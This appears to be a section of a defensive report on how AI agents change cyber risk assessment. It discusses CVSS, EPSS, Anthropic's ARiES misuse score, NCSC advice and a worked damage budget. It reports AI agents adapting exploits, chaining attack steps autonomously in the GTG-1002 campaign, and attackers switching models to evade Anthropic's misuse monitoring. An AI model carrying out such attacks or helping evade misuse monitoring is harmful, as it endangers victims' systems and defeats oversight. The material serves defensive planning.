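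CVSS and EPSS rate individual software flaws. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains both. CVSS scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, using facts such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. An optional part of version 4 takes account of whether anyone has reported attacks or published demonstration code. A flaw that gives a remote stranger full control of one system scores 9.3 if attackers are already using it, 8.9 if there is only demonstration code and 8.1 if there is neither. The first score counts as "critical" and the other two as "high", which matters to an organisation that sets repair deadlines by label.

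EPSS scores come from a statistical model that is trained on past exploitation and updates its estimates daily. The scores should therefore eventually reflect a change in attackers' behaviour, but only after some attackers have been seen exploiting flaws in the new way.

### Assumptions that cheap code weakens

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a widespread campaign in February 2026 in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services and compromised several devices. This case counts against an assumption risk assessors have often made, that few people can use a documented technique. The devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and the attacker already had passwords stolen in earlier incidents. AI seems to have done more to help the attacker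 reach many targets than to make difficult attacks possible.

Assessors should ask whether an AI agent the attacker could obtain would be able to do each step of an attack, rather than how skilled the attacker is. Agents can now often adapt a public exploit to an unpatched system, so assessors should raise the estimated chance of success for that step, even for amateurs. There is too little evidence about how agents perform inside well-defended networks to support a single figure, so a wide range would be better.

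*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that a lack of skill used to stop most people who might have attempted a complete attack, and that this barrier is weakening. This is plausible, especially now that agents have improved. But the firm relies on Anthropic's data about banned accounts, which do not show what the people using those accounts could do without AI.

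Another common assumption is that a flaw is less urgent if no exploit code is public. This was reasonable when someone skilled had to study the flaw and write the code. The attacker whose server Google examined had agents that did this work from published fixes, so the release of a fix can now lead to an exploit before organisations have installed the fix. Attackers may also have exploit code that nobody has shared publicly.

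Treating every flaw as urgent would also be a mistake. In early November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month, as Martin reported. No company can test and install that many fixes at once, and attackers have historically used only a small share of published flaws. A sensible compromise is to keep lowering a flaw's priority for lack of exploit code in systems that outsiders cannot reach, but to stop doing so in internet-facing systems. CVSS makes this easy because a flaw is scored as already under attack unless the assessor enters a less severe value. A high EPSS score is still a good reason to fix a flaw sooner, but organisations now have less reason to wait when the score is low.

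Assessors have also taken a wide range of techniques as a sign of a skilled attacker. Guru and colleagues note that the median account they studied used AI for 16 techniques, and suggest that such breadth might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years earlier. They give no figures from that time, so their suggestion is informed opinion. It is still a useful warning, because investigators who find 16 techniques in the records of a break-in might wrongly conclude that a state was responsible, and the company could then spend its money on the wrong threat.

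### Inputs that change less

The cost of an incident depends mostly on the victim. Halting a factory for a day or telling 100,000 customers that their data has leaked costs the same whoever wrote the attack code. Attackers' aims should also be fairly stable. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change them fundamentally, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks.

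A faster attack can do more damage. A company's damage estimate may assume that staff will isolate an infected machine by the next morning, before the intruder has reached anything important. If an AI agent can take over the network overnight, that estimate is too low. Assessors should therefore recalculate damage figures that depend on a human response time, and can keep most of the others unchanged.

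Many small organisations have assumed that they will face few attempted attacks because they are not worth an attacker's time. Agents greatly reduce the time an attacker needs for each attempt, so these organisations should expect more attempts even if they have nothing new to steal.

### Anthropic's score for AI misuse

Anthropic ranked its banned accounts by the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts.

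| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of harmful intent, technical skill, intelligence about the user, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how easily the interface allows automation |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences |

The score measures how much an AI model contributed to something harmful. Its second part, "vulnerability", covers the model's side of that, not flaws in the victim's software.

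Guru and colleagues add the parts because multiplying them would give low scores to cases they want to see. One of their examples is an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. Suppose this user gets 5 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact. The sum is 55, above the average of 46.8 for the banned accounts. Multiplying the three parts as fractions of their maximums would give only 8 out of 100, and analysts might never look at the case.

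Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score. After removing the points for skill, Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the remaining score, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The correlation between the score and the number of techniques was about as weak, at 0.27.

The GTG-1002 campaign scored 100, the maximum. The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the top score to how the group's agents linked the steps and made tactical decisions. That explanation fits, but the group had also broken into government systems, and Anthropic's investigators presumably knew this when they assigned the points for impact.

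Guru and colleagues themselves raise the most important objection, which is that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It ranks cases by how concerning they are. A score of 80 does not mean that an attack is twice as likely to work, or would do twice the damage, as one with a score of 40, so organisations should not use the score in risk calculations.

The low correlation with skill also probably understates how much skill matters. Claude graded each user's skill from their requests and use of tools, so an expert who gave an agent brief instructions may have been graded as a beginner. Such errors weaken the measured correlation. Anthropic also selected well-documented accounts, which probably left out many people who tried something once and gave up. If those were the least capable users, their absence would weaken the correlation further.

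Guru and colleagues defend the score by showing that removing the points for skill hardly changes the ranking of accounts (the correlation between the two rankings is 0.96). But skill is only one component of a part of the score worth 35 points, and removing a small component from a total seldom changes the ranking much. The test shows that the ranking depends little on the skill grades, which is weaker than showing that skill doesn't matter.

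Some of the other findings may partly result from the scoring method. Lateral movement, which means moving between machines in a network, was the strongest marker of a high score, and the 54 accounts that used AI for it averaged 56.4. But Anthropic describes lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight in its scoring. The link may be real, since someone moving through a network has usually broken into it, but the scores are not independent evidence for it because they were calculated with that weight.

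Mishcon de Reya adds that the most capable attackers may use other companies' models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so the data probably understate what they do. A company under attack cannot calculate an ARiES score for its attackers, because it cannot see their requests to a model. It can still apply the idea behind the score by giving less weight to how many techniques an intruder uses and more to whether the intruder is working inside the network and linking the steps quickly.

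### Autonomous behaviour in ATT&CK

Companies often use ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, to check which techniques their alarms would detect. The catalogue describes what an attacker did at each step. If a person and an AI agent use the same ten techniques in the same order, their attacks have the same ten entries, even if the person took a week and the agent an hour.

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues proposed new categories that would cut across the existing ones and describe how an attacker links techniques. For example, an agent might run a whole sequence of steps, change its plan in response to what it finds, act without human intervention, or select its own targets. Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE, which has since added some AI-related techniques in its October release. It is easier to fit a new technique into the existing structure than a category that describes who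 made the decisions.

If incident reports recorded autonomy consistently, as proposed, researchers could find out whether autonomous attacks succeed more often or do more damage, which nobody can now work out from the catalogue. Anthropic can read an attacker's exchanges with Claude, but a victim normally has only the traces left on its machines. Many classifications made from those traces alone would be guesses, because rapid commands might come from an agent or from an ordinary script written in advance.

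Companies can already record the time between an intruder's steps, the number of attempts, and whether the intruder changed approach after an error. These measurements do not require guessing whether an AI was involved, and they are more useful for planning than such a guess. If the time from the first break-in to the second compromised machine has fallen from days to minutes, the company needs a faster response in either case.

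### A worked budget

Suppose a company expects four serious attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and a success would cost it $500,000. The expected damage is:

4 × 2% × $500,000 = $40,000 a year

Now suppose that AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%:

8 × 3% × $500,000 = $120,000 a year

Expected damage has tripled although the cost of an incident is unchanged. If the company can cut the success rate to 1%, expected damage returns to $40,000, even with twice as many attempts. To get the same result by changing only one other factor, it would have to reduce the cost of an incident to about $167,000 or the number of attempts to below three a year.

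The change also affects which controls are worth buying. A control that cuts the success rate by two-thirds would have saved about $27,000 a year before AI and now saves $80,000. If it costs $50,000 a year, it would have lost money before but is now worth buying. Better backups that reduce the cost of an incident by 30% would have saved $12,000 a year and now save $36,000, even though the cost of an incident is the one input that AI has not changed.

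However, the two controls together save less than the sum of what each would save alone. Once the first control has reduced expected damage to $40,000, the backups save only another $12,000. Buying both saves $92,000, not the $116,000 found by adding the separate estimates. Assessors should therefore start with the control that saves the most for its cost, then recalculate the savings from the remaining controls after each purchase.

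The chance of a successful attack matters as well as the average damage. On these figures, the chance of at least one in a year rises from about 8% to 22%. A large company can treat the losses as a business expense, but a small one that could not survive losing $500,000 has good reason to keep the backups and to spend more on protection than the average damage alone would justify.

Controls also differ in how well they withstand repeated attempts. If a control lets through 1% of attempts at random, eight attempts have about an 8% chance of producing at least one success, but 80 attempts have a 55% chance. Training staff to recognise fraudulent messages is roughly this kind of control, since someone will eventually be fooled. Disconnecting an old server from the internet, by contrast, blocks direct attempts to reach it from outside, however many there are. When agents make it easy to try many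 times, controls that remove an opportunity become more valuable relative to those that only lower each attempt's chance of success.

None of the inputs is known precisely. If the company thinks it will face between 4 and 16 attempts, with a success rate between 1% and 5%, its expected damage could be from $20,000 to $400,000. Looking for controls that pay for themselves across most of that range makes more sense than arguing about whether the true success rate is 2% or 3%.

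### The NCSC's December advice

The most direct official advice is the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, the day AISI announced that OpenAI's models had solved Zero Energy. The agency wrote that the progress of leading AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date and thinks organisations may need to reassess risks they had accepted as manageable.

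A risk assessment from early 2025 could not have accounted for an agent that gets through a hardened network for $168. Accepted risks deserve particular attention because people rarely revisit them. For example, a company may have left an old server running because only an expert could have exploited it, and that may no longer be true.

The NCSC sets out three priorities, in order.

1. Reduce and defend what is connected to the internet. Organisations should disconnect whatever does not need to be there, and put many other systems behind a login service or a private network connection. They should install security fixes on the rest "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor it continuously.
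2. Take old systems offline. If nobody can scan, update or monitor an internet-facing system, its owner should plan to replace or remove it, and meanwhile assume that an attacker may already have got in.
3. Strengthen everything else. This includes passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic login, or multi-factor authentication where passkeys are not possible. It also includes tested backups and practice in responding to incidents.

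The order matches the budget example, since the first two priorities remove opportunities altogether. The deadline of hours will be the hardest part to meet, because most organisations already fall behind with fixes, as Verizon's figures show, and a hurried update can break a system that customers depend on. Disconnecting unnecessary systems first leaves fewer to update in a hurry.

NCSC New Zealand similarly advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in, to have a response plan, and to begin reducing their exposure by finding out which systems they have and which are reachable from the internet. It singles out administrators' login pages, old systems and industrial equipment. Assuming a break-in helps with budgeting because it justifies some spending on detection and recovery, which a company that looks only at the success rate might neglect.

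*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft published in October, covers how technology risks should be reported to an organisation's senior leaders. Departments record their risks in registers, which the organisation combines with its other business risks into one profile. These registers would be a good place to record the assumptions behind each estimate, for example that only a skilled attacker could exploit a particular system. Reviewers could then find every estimate that depends on an outdated assumption without repeating the whole assessment.

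Annual reviews are probably too infrequent for estimates that depend on attackers' abilities. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that risk assumptions "can become outdated in months, not years". Damage figures can usually wait for the annual review, but a company could also review its estimates of attack attempts and success rates whenever an important new ability becomes widely available. Open-weight models reach such abilities some months after the leading models, which gives organisations some notice.

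### Whether the basics are enough

Some security professionals would say that none of this requires a new risk assessment, because the right defences are the same as before. The NCSC itself said in November that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and Martin quotes its statement that AI "does not make established cyber security controls obsolete". The attacker in GAO's example relied on weak passwords. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that leading models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly through basic means such as exposed passwords.

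This is a good argument about what to buy first. A company without multi-factor authentication should not spend its money on an elaborate AI defence. The NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, has also warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, because ideas for autonomous defence are not mature enough to rely on.

It is a weaker argument for leaving the estimates alone. In the budget example, the control that cuts the success rate could be as ordinary as multi-factor authentication. The company would still have rejected it under the old figures, because it cost $50,000 and would save an estimated $27,000. Many organisations know the basics but have decided that they can't afford all of them, and a revised assessment could change that decision. The NCSC's two posts are also compatible because the recommended controls are familiar, but the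 expected loss from not having them has gone up.

Past attacks also cannot show that basic defences will continue to be enough. Attackers usually choose the easiest targets, so as long as many organisations are badly defended, most incidents will involve basic failures, even if agents could also breach well-defended organisations. Although the test had limits, Zero Energy was compromised despite following many recommended practices, which is a reason not to set the success rate near zero for a company that has met the basic standards. The NCSC also warns that future attack tools may be harder to detect than today's, so assessors who rely on noticing intruders should check that assumption more often than most others.
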